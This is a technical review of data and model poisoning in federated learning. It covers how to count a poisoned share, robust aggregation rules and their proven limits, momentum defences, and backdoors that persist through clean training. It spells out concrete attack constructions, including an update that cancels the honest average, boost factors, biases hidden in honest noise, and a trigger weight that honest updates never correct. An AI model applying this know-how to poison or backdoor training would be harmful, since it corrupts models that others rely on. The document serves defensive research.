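# Poisoning a small fraction of gradient updates, and what it means for federated learning

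## Federated training and the ways to count a poisoned fraction

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or institutions that own it. A central server sends out the model, participants called clients train it on their own data, and the server merges the changes they send back. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). Google now uses the method for its phone keyboard, Gboard. Apple has used it for its own keyboard and for the classifier that detects "Hey Siri", and the Chinese bank WeBank has used it to predict credit risk.

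The server never sees the clients' data, which protects privacy but also means the server cannot fully check what a client did before reporting back. A client under an attacker's control can send a change that damages the model or plants a hidden behaviour in it, an attack known as poisoning. Researchers disagree widely about how much of the training an attacker must control for this to work, partly because they disagree about what to count. In some results the attacker needs only a single participant, and in others a fifth of them or more.

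### The gradient step and the federated round

A neural network is a long list of numbers, its parameters. Call the whole list w. A loss function L(w) measures the model's errors on some training data, and the gradient ∇L(w) gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter grew slightly. Training moves every parameter a short way in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η ∇L(w)

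The learning rate η sets the length of each step. Training software usually computes the gradient on a small random batch of examples, takes a step, and repeats this with new batches many thousands of times.

Federated learning organises these steps into rounds. Suppose N clients exist. At the start of round t the server picks n of them at random and sends them the current parameters wₜ. Each chosen client k takes some gradient steps on its own data and ends up with slightly different parameters. The difference between those and wₜ is the client's update, Δₖ. The server collects the n updates and applies their weighted average:

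wₜ₊₁ = wₜ + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + … + pₙΔₙ

Here pₖ is client k's share of all the training examples that the chosen clients hold, so the weights add up to 1. Some systems also multiply the average by a separate server learning rate. If a client takes only one gradient step before reporting, its update is the gradient times −η, so the literature uses "poisoned gradients" and "poisoned updates" almost interchangeably. Clients usually take several local steps, because phones upload slowly and McMahan and colleagues found that extra computation on each client cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. They considered clients that "send corrupted updates" beyond the scope of their work.

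Averaging dilutes each client's update. With 50 clients holding equal amounts of data, each update counts for a fiftieth of the result. But averaging doesn't limit the length of an update, so a client that multiplies its own by 50 gets its full original update into the model. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, call this multiplier a boost factor. A server can respond by scaling down any update that exceeds a fixed length (norm clipping), or by replacing the average with a formula that outliers affect less (robust aggregation). In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) examined 14 federated-learning platforms from industry and universities and found robust aggregation rules in only three.

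### Many phones or a few institutions

Federated systems come in two very different sizes, which *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) calls cross-device and cross-silo.

In cross-device learning, the clients are phones or other devices. By the survey's estimates, a typical application has between a million and ten billion clients, selects 50 to 5,000 for each round, and needs 500 to 10,000 rounds. A phone might be available only when it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, and it will probably take part in training a given model at most once. For example, *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) describes Gboard models that are deployed after several thousand rounds, each with a small subset of devices. For a more recent English Gboard model, *Toward provably private learning from federated data*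 (2026) reports 6,500 devices per round and 5,000 rounds, or 32.5 million updates in total.

In cross-silo learning, the clients are between 2 and 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, and normally all or most of them take part in every round. One bad client among ten hospitals is therefore a tenth of the system throughout training, while one bad phone among a hundred million may never be selected. Avent and colleagues likewise note that an attacker with a single client may have an insignificant effect in cross-device learning but an enormous one in cross-silo learning.

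### What the attacker sends, and why

An attacker can corrupt an update directly or through the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the client's software and sends any update it chooses. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, for instance by swapping labels, and the client follows the normal training procedure but computes a harmful update from them.

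Data poisoning is more limited than model poisoning, because no set of examples can produce some updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the function max(x, y). Its slope with respect to either input is always 0 or 1, so no choice of data will produce a slope of 7, but a model poisoner can write 7 into the update directly. However, feeding bad data to a phone is much easier than breaking into its software, so a data poisoner can plausibly control more phones. Many attacks combine the two methods, and *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a survey and benchmark of poisoning in federated learning, classes these as hybrid.

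Attackers also differ in their goals. An availability attack aims to make the model useless, or at least much worse, on ordinary inputs. A backdoor changes the output only when the input contains a chosen trigger or feature. The survey by Avent and colleagues gives the example of an image classifier that labels green cars as birds and gets every other car right. Researchers score an availability attack by the accuracy the model loses, and a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. The same number of malicious clients can therefore do little damage by one measure and a lot by the other.

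A backdoor may need fewer malicious clients, since its target is narrower and most honest clients may hold no data relevant to it. That advantage shrinks when honest clients hold correctly labelled examples of the inputs under attack, as Sun and colleagues deliberately allow, because those clients' updates can counteract the backdoor.

Chen and colleagues use "Byzantine attack" to mean an availability attack, but theorists use "Byzantine" for any participant that may send anything, whatever its purpose.

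### Four fractions

A statement such as "the attacker controlled 1%" can refer to at least four different quantities:

- The share of clients is the number of malicious clients divided by all N clients that the server could call on.
- The per-round share is the number of malicious updates in one round divided by the n updates that the server combines in that round.
- The share of rounds is the number of rounds with at least one malicious update divided by the number of all rounds.
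- The share of the run is the number of malicious updates, or of poisoned training examples, divided by all those that go into training from start to finish.

If ten equal-sized hospitals all send an update every round and one is malicious, it makes up 10% of the clients and sends 10% of the updates, both in each round and over the whole run. However, 100% of the rounds include a malicious update. These percentages differ much more when clients are randomly sampled each round.

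If 0.1% of a large population of phones are malicious and the server randomly samples 50 phones per round, on average 0.1% of the updates will be malicious. The chance that a round contains only honest phones is 0.999⁵⁰, or about 95.1%, so only about 4.9% of rounds contain any malicious update. If the server samples 1,000 phones instead, that share rises to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. At the size of the recent Gboard rounds, practically every round contains a malicious update.

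| Phones sampled per round | Malicious share of all updates | Rounds with at least one malicious update | Average per-round share in those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% | 0.16% |
| 6,500 | 0.1% | over 99% | 0.1% |

(The calculation treats the draws as independent. Strictly, the number of malicious clients in a round follows a hypergeometric distribution, since the server does not pick the same phone twice in a round, but with millions of phones the difference is negligible.)

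The attacker is equally strong in all three rows. Its updates arrive rarely in small rounds, where each makes up at least a fiftieth of the round, and constantly in large rounds, where each is heavily diluted. Dilution protects the model only if the attacker cannot boost its updates. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that sampling more clients per round made model poisoning worse under plain averaging, because a single boosted update was enough to stop further learning and larger rounds were more likely to include one. Under the robust rules they tested, the number of clients sampled made no noticeable difference.

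The average malicious share also hides how high that share can get in a single round. Suppose a fifth of all clients are malicious and the server samples ten at a time. The expected share per round is 20%, but malicious clients will form a majority in about one round in 157, and the chance of at least one such round in 500 is about 96%. This matters because robust aggregation rules generally assume an honest majority among the updates they combine. Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) proved in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* that when samples are small, some rounds will have a malicious majority with high probability. They also noted that most earlier theory avoided the issue by assuming that every client reports in every round.

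The poisoned share of the data can also differ from the poisoned share of the updates. The averaging formula weights clients by how many examples they hold. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider it realistic for a data poisoner to load a phone with up to 100 times the average amount of data. If the server accepts that much data and weights by it, poisoned clients making up 0.1% of the total supply about 9% of the training examples, and their updates get the same share of the weight.

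### Which fraction the evidence measures

Theoretical work mostly uses the per-round share. For example, *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) allows up to q of m machines to misbehave in each iteration. It assumes that all m machines report in every round, so its bound applies directly to ten hospitals that all report each round, but not to phones sampled from a larger population.

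Backdoor simulations often have malicious clients participate at fixed intervals. Sun and colleagues compared these "fixed frequency" attacks with random sampling, using 30 clients per round. They treated 3.3% malicious clients as equivalent to one in every round, and 0.33% as one in every tenth round. The average number of malicious updates is the same under both schemes, but random sampling at 3.3% would leave about 36% of rounds with no malicious clients. In their experiments the two kinds of attack behaved similarly, with fixed-frequency attacks slightly more effective. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) justifies fixed-frequency attacks on the grounds that they reduce random variation and make methods easier to compare.

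The substitution is reasonable when it stands for an occasional malicious client, but misleading when a simulation guarantees the attacker several places in every round. Chen and colleagues consider a server that samples ten of 100 clients each round. To be 99% confident that a round includes at least four malicious clients, the attacker would need to control about 71 of the 100, far more than the 40 a reader might infer from "four in ten, every round". They also object to attacks that assume participation in consecutive rounds, because at this sampling rate the chance that a particular client is selected in five given consecutive rounds is 1 in 100,000.

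Other experiments count attacked rounds. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), the attacker controls exactly one device in each round it joins, and its strength is measured by the number of those rounds, which is at least 40. That number is not enough to estimate how many phones an attacker would need without also knowing the population, the sample size and the length of training.

Research on data poisoning counts poisoned examples, but not always over the same period. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, reduced an image classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. That 1% was a share of the batch at every training step, and the attacker could recalculate its examples each time. In slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Apostol Vassilev puts the amount of poisoned data that can induce failures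 at only about 0.001%. The smaller percentage does not necessarily mean a stronger attack, because the kind of failure and the attacker's freedom to adapt matter as much.

Studies that simulate deployed systems count the poisoned fraction as a share of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimated that an attacker could realistically compromise at most about 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. For an app with a billion installations, 0.1% would be a million phones. Their cross-device simulations sampled 25 to 50 clients per round, and they found that at these shares of compromised clients, training with plain averaging still reached high accuracy under availability attacks.

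Four years earlier, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) had proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that no rule that combines updates linearly, as averaging does, can tolerate even one Byzantine participant. The proof is sound, but Shejwalkar and colleagues say their results directly contradict the belief that grew out of it. This leaves the question of why a million phones should do so little if one participant is enough to wreck a training run.

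## Theory: how many corrupted participants a training run can bear

The proof by Blanchard and colleagues assumes that the single corrupted participant reports in every round, knows what everyone else has sent, and can send an update of any length. A hijacked phone rarely has all three advantages, and a server can easily remove the third by limiting the length of updates. Most of the theory since 2017 concerns what an attacker can still do under such a limit.

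### One participant against an average

Suppose n clients send updates V₁ to Vₙ and the server averages them. Client n is malicious and wants the average to equal some vector U. It sends

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + V₂ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

The honest updates cancel out of the sum, which leaves nU, and dividing by n gives U. The attacker can choose any U. The same attack works for any weighted sum in which the attacker's weight is not zero, so changing the weights does not help unless the server already knows whom to exclude.

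Suppose 100 clients train a model with one parameter. The 99 honest clients each send +1, and the attacker wants the average to be −1. It sends 100 × (−1) − 99 = −199, which makes the average (99 − 199)/100 = −1. The model's update is then the same size as it should have been, but in the opposite direction.

A real client does not see the other clients' updates, but it can estimate them by computing an honest update itself, and a rough estimate is enough. If the attacker in the example guesses that honest clients send 0.9 on average, it will send −189.1 and get an average of −0.90.

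Norm clipping removes most of this power. If the server scales any update longer than 1 down to length 1, the −199 becomes −1 and the average is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. Ten malicious clients could lower it to 0.80, and it would take 50 to stop the model from moving. In general, if a share δ of the clients is malicious and the clipping limit is C, the malicious clients can shift the average by at most 2δC from the average of the honest updates.

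The result depends on the clipping limit C. A limit of 10 would let the attacker lower the average to 0.89, while a limit below 1 would shorten the honest updates too. The example also overstates how well clipping works, because its honest updates all point in the same direction. If 99 honest updates of length 1 pointed in such different directions that their sum also had length 1, one malicious update clipped to length 1 could cancel that sum.

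In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) propose a version of clipping that limits how far each update can be from the previous round's result. Their proof applies when up to 10% of participants are malicious, and its error bound contains a constant of 4,000, which they did not try to reduce. Methods in this field often perform much better in experiments than their proofs guarantee.

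### Rules that replace the average

Another approach is to choose an update that lies close to the others. The obvious version picks the update with the smallest total squared distance to the rest. Blanchard and colleagues show that this works against one malicious client but fails against two. One client sends a vector so distant that it moves the centre of all the updates far from the honest ones, and the other sends that centre, which the rule then selects.

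The usual robust aggregation rules avoid this weakness in different ways. Let f be the number of malicious clients the server is designed to withstand.

- The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately.
- The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance, not squared, to all the updates.
- The trimmed mean drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter and averages the rest.
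- Krum, from Blanchard and colleagues, scores each update by the sum of its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours. It returns the update with the lowest score and discards the others.
- Multi-Krum averages the m updates with the lowest scores, where m can be as large as n − f.

In the example with 99 updates of +1 and one of −199, all five rules return +1. Krum's guarantee requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the total number of clients and f is the number of malicious ones, so with 100 clients it covers up to 48 malicious ones.

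To compare such rules, researchers now mostly use a definition from Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule A is (δ, κ)-robust if, for any updates g₁ to gₙ and any subset S that contains a share 1 − δ of them,

‖A(g₁, …, gₙ) − ḡ‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖gᵢ − ḡ‖² over S)

where ḡ is the mean of the updates in S. S stands for the honest clients, and the inequality has to hold for every possible S because the server does not know who is honest. The right-hand side is κ times the variance of the honest updates. A rule with κ = 0.25, for example, never misses the honest mean by more than half the honest spread.

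No rule can achieve κ = 0 when some clients may be malicious. Suppose 90 clients send 0 and ten send 1. If the ten that sent 1 are malicious, the honest clients all agree, and the rule must return 0. If instead ten of the clients that sent 0 are malicious, the honest clients sent 80 zeros and ten ones, with a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 0.31. The server receives the same hundred numbers in both cases, so it returns 0 again and misses the mean by about a third of the standard deviation. The same argument for general n and f shows that κ must be at least f/(n − 2f).

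*Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, February 2026) gave the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust, although practitioners had long preferred it to Krum, and tightened the bounds on Krum. The table applies the paper's formulas to 100 clients, with Multi-Krum averaging n − f updates. Each entry gives a range that contains the exact worst-case squared error, as a multiple of the honest variance.

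| Malicious clients out of 100 | Minimum for any rule | Multi-Krum | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 to 1.33 | 0.98 to 5.89 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.50 to 2.62 | 1.20 to 6.56 |
| 25 | 0.50 | 2.00 to 5.80 | 1.88 to 8.74 |

Krum's error is large even with one malicious client, because it keeps a single client's noisy update and discards the other 99. Multi-Krum retains most of the benefit of averaging, and its worst-case guarantee is better than Krum's in all three rows.

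### The limit of one half

The minimum, f/(n − 2f), grows without bound as f approaches half of n. It is 2 with 40 malicious clients out of 100, and 24.5 with 49.

When exactly half the clients are corrupted, no aggregation formula can guarantee a limit on the error. Suppose 50 clients send +1 and 50 send −1. Either group could be the honest one, and the server receives the same messages in both cases, so whatever it returns will be wrong by at least 1 in one of them. If the groups send +1,000 and −1,000 instead, the error is at least 1,000, and larger values can increase it without limit. To do better, the server would need outside information, such as a trusted dataset of its own.

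An honest majority limits how far malicious clients can move the median. With 51 honest values and 49 malicious ones, the median always lies within the range of the honest values. When malicious clients are the majority, a robust rule such as the median can do more harm than averaging with clipping. If 60 malicious clients send −1 and 40 honest clients send +1, the clipped average is −0.2, but the median is −1.

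The ratio f/(n − 2f) also appears in results on how well a model handles new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) analyses how strongly a trained model depends on any single training example, because models with strong dependence tend to generalise badly. When between a third and a half of clients are malicious, its worst-case bound on this dependence grows with the square root of the ratio. It also finds that clients who can send any update hurt generalisation more than clients who can only poison their data.

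### Bias that hides in the honest spread

All guarantees end when half the clients are malicious, but a much smaller share can still do harm. Each honest client computes its update from a random batch of examples, so honest updates scatter around the true gradient at a typical distance σ. Malicious clients can send updates that stay within this scatter but all lean the same way, and a robust rule cannot tell them from honest ones. According to *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024), they can add a bias of order σ√δ in every round, where δ is the fraction of clients that are malicious. That is about 0.1σ when 1% of the clients are malicious and 0.5σ when 25% are.

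The square root comes from the following calculation. If a share δ of the updates lies at a distance D from the rest, it moves the average by δD and adds roughly δD² to the variance. An attacker who wants to keep the added variance below σ² can choose D up to σ/√δ, which moves the average by σ√δ. When δ is 1%, one update in a hundred is 10σ from the others.

Such an outlier can pass for an honest update only if honest clients sometimes produce outliers too. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if no honest update is longer than some fixed limit, clipping at that limit keeps the shift proportional to δ instead of √δ. The figure of 0.1σ is therefore a worst case over all distributions of honest updates with a given variance. Karimireddy and colleagues also prove that no rule can do better for some of these distributions.

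The harm done by a bias of 0.1σ depends on how large σ is relative to the gradient. Blanchard and colleagues' guarantee for Krum holds only when the noise is small enough. With one malicious client out of 100, the typical noise in an honest update must be less than about a fourteenth of the gradient's length, and with 25, less than about a forty-sixth. Clients can reduce their noise by using larger batches, but the gradient shrinks as training approaches a minimum, so with any fixed batch size the condition eventually fails. Krum may still work after that, but the proof no longer guarantees it.

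Large models also let an attacker make a bigger change to a single parameter. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) point out in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* that two updates can be the same distance apart whether they differ a little in every parameter or a lot in one. If honest updates typically differ by s in each of d parameters, they lie about s√d apart. A malicious client can therefore copy the honest average in every parameter but one and change that one by an amount of order s√d. With a million parameters, this is about 1,000 times the usual difference, and Krum or a similar rule may still select the update.

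The experiments tested this on two image-recognition tasks. On handwritten digits, 27 of 57 clients were malicious and attacked only during the first 50 of 1,000 rounds (the paper calls them epochs). The models trained with Krum and with a rule related to the geometric median did not recover in the remaining 950. On a harder set of colour photographs, with 18 of 39 clients malicious throughout, the model trained with Krum lost 33% of its accuracy, and the median-related rule produced no useful model.

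Their remedy, Bulyan, first selects updates with a rule such as Krum, then averages only the selected values closest to the median for each parameter. This reduces how far an attacker can shift any one parameter from order √d to order 1/√d. With 9 of 39 clients malicious, Bulyan was as accurate as averaging without an attack. But it requires n to be at least 4f + 3, so with 100 clients it tolerates at most 24 malicious ones, half as many as Krum.

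El Mhamdi and colleagues write that a single malicious worker can make training with any of the earlier robust rules produce a useless model, but in their experiments between 23% and 47% of workers were malicious. The √d argument limits how far one parameter can move in a round, but does not directly show how much accuracy the model loses. Bouaziz and colleagues cite a later theorem, from 2023, that the honest mean cannot be estimated to within a threshold that grows with the model's size and with the differences between clients' data.

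### Why a small bias adds up, and how memory helps

Over a long run, a constant bias moves the model further than random noise of the same size. Suppose each combined update contains random noise of typical size s and a constant bias b. Noise from different rounds partly cancels, so after T rounds it has moved the model by about s√T, while the bias has moved it by bT. These distances are equal when T = (s/b)².

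With noise of 1 and a bias of 0.05 per round, each has moved the model by 20 after 400 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, the noise has moved it by 100 and the bias by 500. A bias that the server could never detect in a single round can therefore move the model more than the noise does over a whole run. Adding clients increases the bias relative to the noise, because the noise in an average of n updates shrinks as 1/√n, while the bias stays the same as long as the malicious share does.

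As the model drifts away from the minimum, the honest gradient grows until it balances the bias and the drift stops. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature μ, the gradient at distance x is μx, so a bias of size b moves the model to x = b/μ. The extra loss there is b²/(2μ). For a bias of σ√δ this is δσ²/(2μ), which is larger when the loss is flatter.

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that an error of this order is unavoidable for every rule without memory, meaning a rule that combines each round's updates without tracking which client sent what in earlier rounds. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan are all such rules. Malicious clients can choose their updates so that the round's updates together look like honest ones centred on a slightly different gradient. More rounds do not help, because the updates in every round fit the false gradient equally well.

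The theorem applies only when the number of malicious clients is at least 4(1 + log t), where t is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, that is 32 clients. If 1% of clients are malicious, the server would have to combine about 3,200 updates per round for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore does not prove that one malicious hospital out of ten can defeat every memoryless rule in this way.

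The remedy is to have each client send a running average of its gradients, called momentum, in place of its latest gradient. In each round, client i computes

mᵢ ← (1 − β)gᵢ + βmᵢ

and sends mᵢ. With β = 0.99, this averages roughly the last 100 gradients. Honest noise is independent from one batch to the next, so it shrinks by a factor of about ten, but a steady malicious push does not shrink at all. An attacker that wants to stay inside the honest spread has to reduce its push to match, from about 0.1σ to about 0.01σ at a malicious share of 1%.

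By adjusting β to the length of the run, Karimireddy and colleagues remove the error floor altogether. The average squared gradient falls roughly in proportion to

σ × √((1/n + δ)/T)

The bound therefore tends to zero as T grows, but it also depends on δ, the malicious share, so adding clients stops helping once 1/n is much smaller than δ. In the experiments, 25 clients trained an image classifier, and five of them were malicious (11 for one type of attack). Momentum generally improved all the robust rules tested, including against the "A Little Is Enough" attack.

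All of this requires the same clients to take part in many rounds. Hospitals do, but a phone that takes part once has no earlier gradients to average. The set of malicious clients must also stay fixed. If it changes every round, the impossibility result also applies to rules with memory, so participants who attack intermittently are a separate problem.

### Clients whose data differ

Momentum averages away the randomness of batches but not lasting differences between clients, such as those between a children's hospital and a cancer clinic. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) find in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that batch noise and differing data each leave an error floor, and that momentum lowers only the part due to noise. They also prove matching lower bounds, so a better analysis will not remove the rest. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*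 (2026), by contrast, considers settings where the honest clients' differences vanish at a shared solution. Malicious clients then cannot deviate without standing out, and the server can exclude them.

*Fixing by Mixing* measures the differences between clients with a number, G². For any model parameters, the average squared distance between a client's full gradient and the honest mean gradient is at most G². With a robust rule, the squared gradient of the final model is at most 4κG² plus a term that shrinks to zero as training continues. No method can guarantee less than the order of δG².

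For the coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and Krum, κ is around 1 or more even when very few clients are malicious, so their guarantees barely improve as the attacker controls fewer clients. Allouah and colleagues correct this by replacing every update with the average of the n − f updates nearest to it, including itself, before applying one of these rules. This makes κ proportional to δ. At a malicious share of 1%, ignoring constants, κ falls from about 1 to about 0.01.

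Rules that favor updates near the middle can also treat unusual but honest clients as attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a digit classifier with 16 clients and no attacker, on data in which half the examples showed one digit, a quarter another, and so on. Models trained with the two median rules reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they failed to recognize the other eight. Using such a rule to defend against a rare attacker may reduce accuracy more than the attack would.

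Differences between clients' data can lower the limit below one half. *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) allows the differences between clients to grow with the overall gradient, at a rate B. The largest share of corrupted clients that any method can withstand in general is then just under 1/(2 + B²). This limit is one half when B = 0, a third when B = 1, about 9% when B = 3, and about 1% when B = 10.

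The proof constructs a case in which most honest clients' losses barely depend on the model. For example, 20 of 100 clients might pull the model strongly towards one solution and 20 equally strongly towards another, while the other 60 have nearly flat losses. Either group of 20 could be malicious, and the other 60 clients give the server little information about which one is, so the server is in effect choosing between two equal groups. If B is large enough, the two solutions can be arbitrarily far apart.

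This is a worst case over a class of problems, and a particular problem may be much easier. In one of their own experiments, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues trained a linear regression with seven honest clients, each holding one distinct data point, and three malicious ones. Neighbour averaging followed by a trimmed mean succeeded against the attacks they tried.

Methods that make clients' updates more alike can also reduce the share of malicious clients that training can withstand. Bucketing, for example, averages updates in random groups before applying a robust rule, but a single malicious update can spoil its whole group. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (2026) notes that with groups of two, a rule that could withstand a malicious share of one half can withstand only a quarter in the worst case.

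### A bound that holds for every defence

All the results so far concern particular kinds of aggregation rule or particular assumptions about the honest clients. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019), in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks*, prove one that applies to any learning method with any defence built in. Choose some bad outcome, such as the final model misclassifying a particular image, and let μ be the probability that it happens without an attack. An attacker who controls k of m participants and can alter a fraction p of what each of them sends can raise that probability to

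μ^(1 − pk/m)

An attacker with full control of half the participants raises a 1% chance of failure to 10%. Full control of a tenth of them raises it to 1.6%, and of a hundredth to 1.05%.

The attacker in the proof sends only updates that an honest participant could have sent. When its turn comes, it draws a plausible update and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, it sends the update; otherwise it draws again. Filtering out abnormal updates is useless against this attack, because each update is normal on its own and only the selection is malicious. The size of the model makes no difference to the attack.

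An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (2018), gives a different formula, in which the attack multiplies the probability of a good outcome by 1 − pk/m. This formula cannot be right in general. If the bad outcome could never happen without an attack, an attacker limited to plausible contributions cannot produce it, yet the formula gives it a probability of pk/m. The 2019 formula gives zero in this case.

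The theorem rules out perfect safety for any system that already has some chance of failing, however small the share of malicious participants. But the guaranteed effect is small when that share is small, and the attacker must be able to sample from every participant's data distribution to run its simulations. The formula gives the least that the best attacker can achieve, and Mahloujifar and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed for specific systems have done considerably better.

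## Theory: how many corrupted rounds a training run can bear

Most of the guarantees so far assume that the same clients attack throughout a run. An attacker may instead appear in only a few rounds, because the server rarely selects the phones it controls or because it wants to avoid detection. The attack-free rounds in between can then repair some of the damage.

### How clean steps undo a poisoned one

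Near a minimum with curvature μ, a clean step with learning rate η multiplies the model's distance from the minimum by 1 − ημ. If ημ is 0.01, each clean step removes 1% of the remaining distance, so a displacement D shrinks to 0.99ⁿD after n steps. Half of it remains after 69 steps, and about 1% after 458. The bound in *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Distributed Gradient Descent* (2024) has the same exponential decay, which is typical of smooth losses that curve upwards in every direction.

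If the attacker attacks every 100 steps, always in the same direction, the error settles into a cycle. It falls to about 0.58D just before each attack and jumps to about 1.58D just after, with an average of D. The average rises to 10D with an attack every ten steps and to 100D with an attack every step. In this model, the average error grows in proportion to the share of attacked steps, and there is no threshold at which training suddenly fails.

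The number of phones per round does not affect the average error. Suppose one malicious update among 50 moves the model by D, so that one among 1,000 moves it by D/20. If 0.1% of phones are malicious, the server receives on average 0.05 malicious updates per round in the first case and one in the second. The average error per round is D/20 in both cases.

This analysis requires a limit on D, for example from norm clipping. Under plain averaging, one corrupted round can move the model any distance, so no fixed number of clean rounds is enough to bring it back. The finished model keeps the full effect of an attack in the last step, but only 1% of the effect of one 458 steps before the end.

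*Last-Iterate Convergence of Clipped SGD with Linear Decay* (2026) counts attacked steps directly. An attacker may replace up to q of the T gradients in a run with any vectors it likes, and the training method clips every gradient. If the noise has finite variance, the part of the error bound due to noise is proportional to

√((ℓ + q)/T)

where ℓ is about 6.7 for a guarantee that holds with 99% probability. Over 10,000 steps, 100 attacked ones make this term four times as large as it would be with none. The method needs an upper limit on q in advance and takes shorter steps as that limit rises, so a cautious setting slows training even if nobody attacks.

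If a constant share of steps is under attack, the error term never shrinks to zero, however long the run. *A Mirror Descent-Based Algorithm* similarly requires the total corruption up to step t to grow more slowly than √t for the error to vanish. Its algorithm takes long steps at first to remove the starting error quickly, then shorter ones once the accumulated corruption dominates.

### Changes that clean training leaves in place

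The rate of 1% per step applies to one direction in parameter space, and a large model has many directions with much less curvature. If the curvature is 100 times smaller, a displacement takes about 46,000 clean steps to fall to 1% of its original size. If the honest data give no gradient along a direction, clean training never undoes a change there.

A backdoor can survive any number of clean updates. For example, suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₂ is 1 if the input contains the trigger and 0 otherwise. With squared error as the loss, the gradient for w₂ is proportional to x₂ times the prediction error. If honest clients have no inputs with the trigger, x₂ is always 0 in their data, so their updates never change w₂. If one poisoned step sets w₂ to 5, it will still be 5 after a million clean steps.

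In a real network the same parameters process triggered and ordinary inputs, so clean training can weaken a backdoor, though only experiments can measure how fast. But the effect is often weak. *Selective Amnesia* (2022), a paper on removing backdoors, points out that a backdoored model already labels most clean examples correctly, so the errors that drive the gradient are very small. According to *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026), completely removing a backdoor in a linearised model of the network requires training that pushes directly against the backdoor's direction. Honest clients who have never seen the trigger would do that only by chance.

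Convergence theorems bound the loss or the gradient on honest data, so they do not rule out such backdoors. In the example, the loss on honest data can reach its minimum while w₂ is still 5. The theorems about attacked rounds therefore guarantee protection against availability attacks, but they guarantee protection against a backdoor only if the backdoor raises the loss on honest data.

### Attackers who change identity

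Momentum protects against a small steady bias if the malicious clients stay the same. Dorfman and colleagues study what happens when the set of malicious clients changes, for instance because an attacker moves between machines to avoid detection, or a software update opens a security hole in one machine and closes it in another. In their setting, fewer than half the clients are malicious at any moment, but every client may be malicious at some point in the run.

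Long memory then hurts the server, because a client that turns honest keeps sending a running average that contains its old malicious gradients. Dorfman and colleagues construct a case with three clients, one of them malicious at a time, where the malicious role passes to the next client after a third of the memory window. With β = 0.99 the window is about 100 rounds, so each client attacks for about 33 rounds and is honest for about 67. Since 0.99⁶⁷ is 0.51, about half the bias remains in a client's average when its next turn comes. All three averages are always biased in the same direction, so no robust rule can recover the honest average from them.

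Their method, DynaBRO, keeps its memory within a single round. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each client computes 2ᴶ gradients at the current parameters and sends them. The server combines them with a robust rule in three ways:

- A₀ uses one gradient from each client.
- A₁ uses each client's average over the first half of its gradients.
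- A₂ uses each client's average over all of them.

It then updates the model with

A₀ + 2ᴶ(A₂ − A₁)

The probability of drawing a given J is 1/2ᴶ, which cancels the factor 2ᴶ. Averaged over J, the differences between the results for successive batch sizes add up to the result for the largest batch allowed, which is about T gradients per client. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the largest batch is 8,192 gradients per client, but each client computes only about 13 per round on average. Larger batches reduce the noise that can conceal an attack, and the average bias in a round falls to the order of 1/√T.

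The factor 2ᴶ becomes dangerous if a client turns malicious partway through a round, because it magnifies any discrepancy between A₁ and A₂. The server therefore checks whether the two are as close as honest noise would make them, and uses A₀ alone if they are not. This limits the harm in such a round. If S is the number of rounds in which identities change midway, the average squared gradient is at most of the order of

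1/√T + S/T

leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is nearly the usual rate for attackers who never change. The second is no larger as long as S is at most about √T, and beyond that the bound gets worse in proportion to S. This allows about 100 such rounds in 10,000, or 1%, and about 1,000 in a million, or 0.1%. The tolerated number grows with the length of the run, but the tolerated share shrinks.

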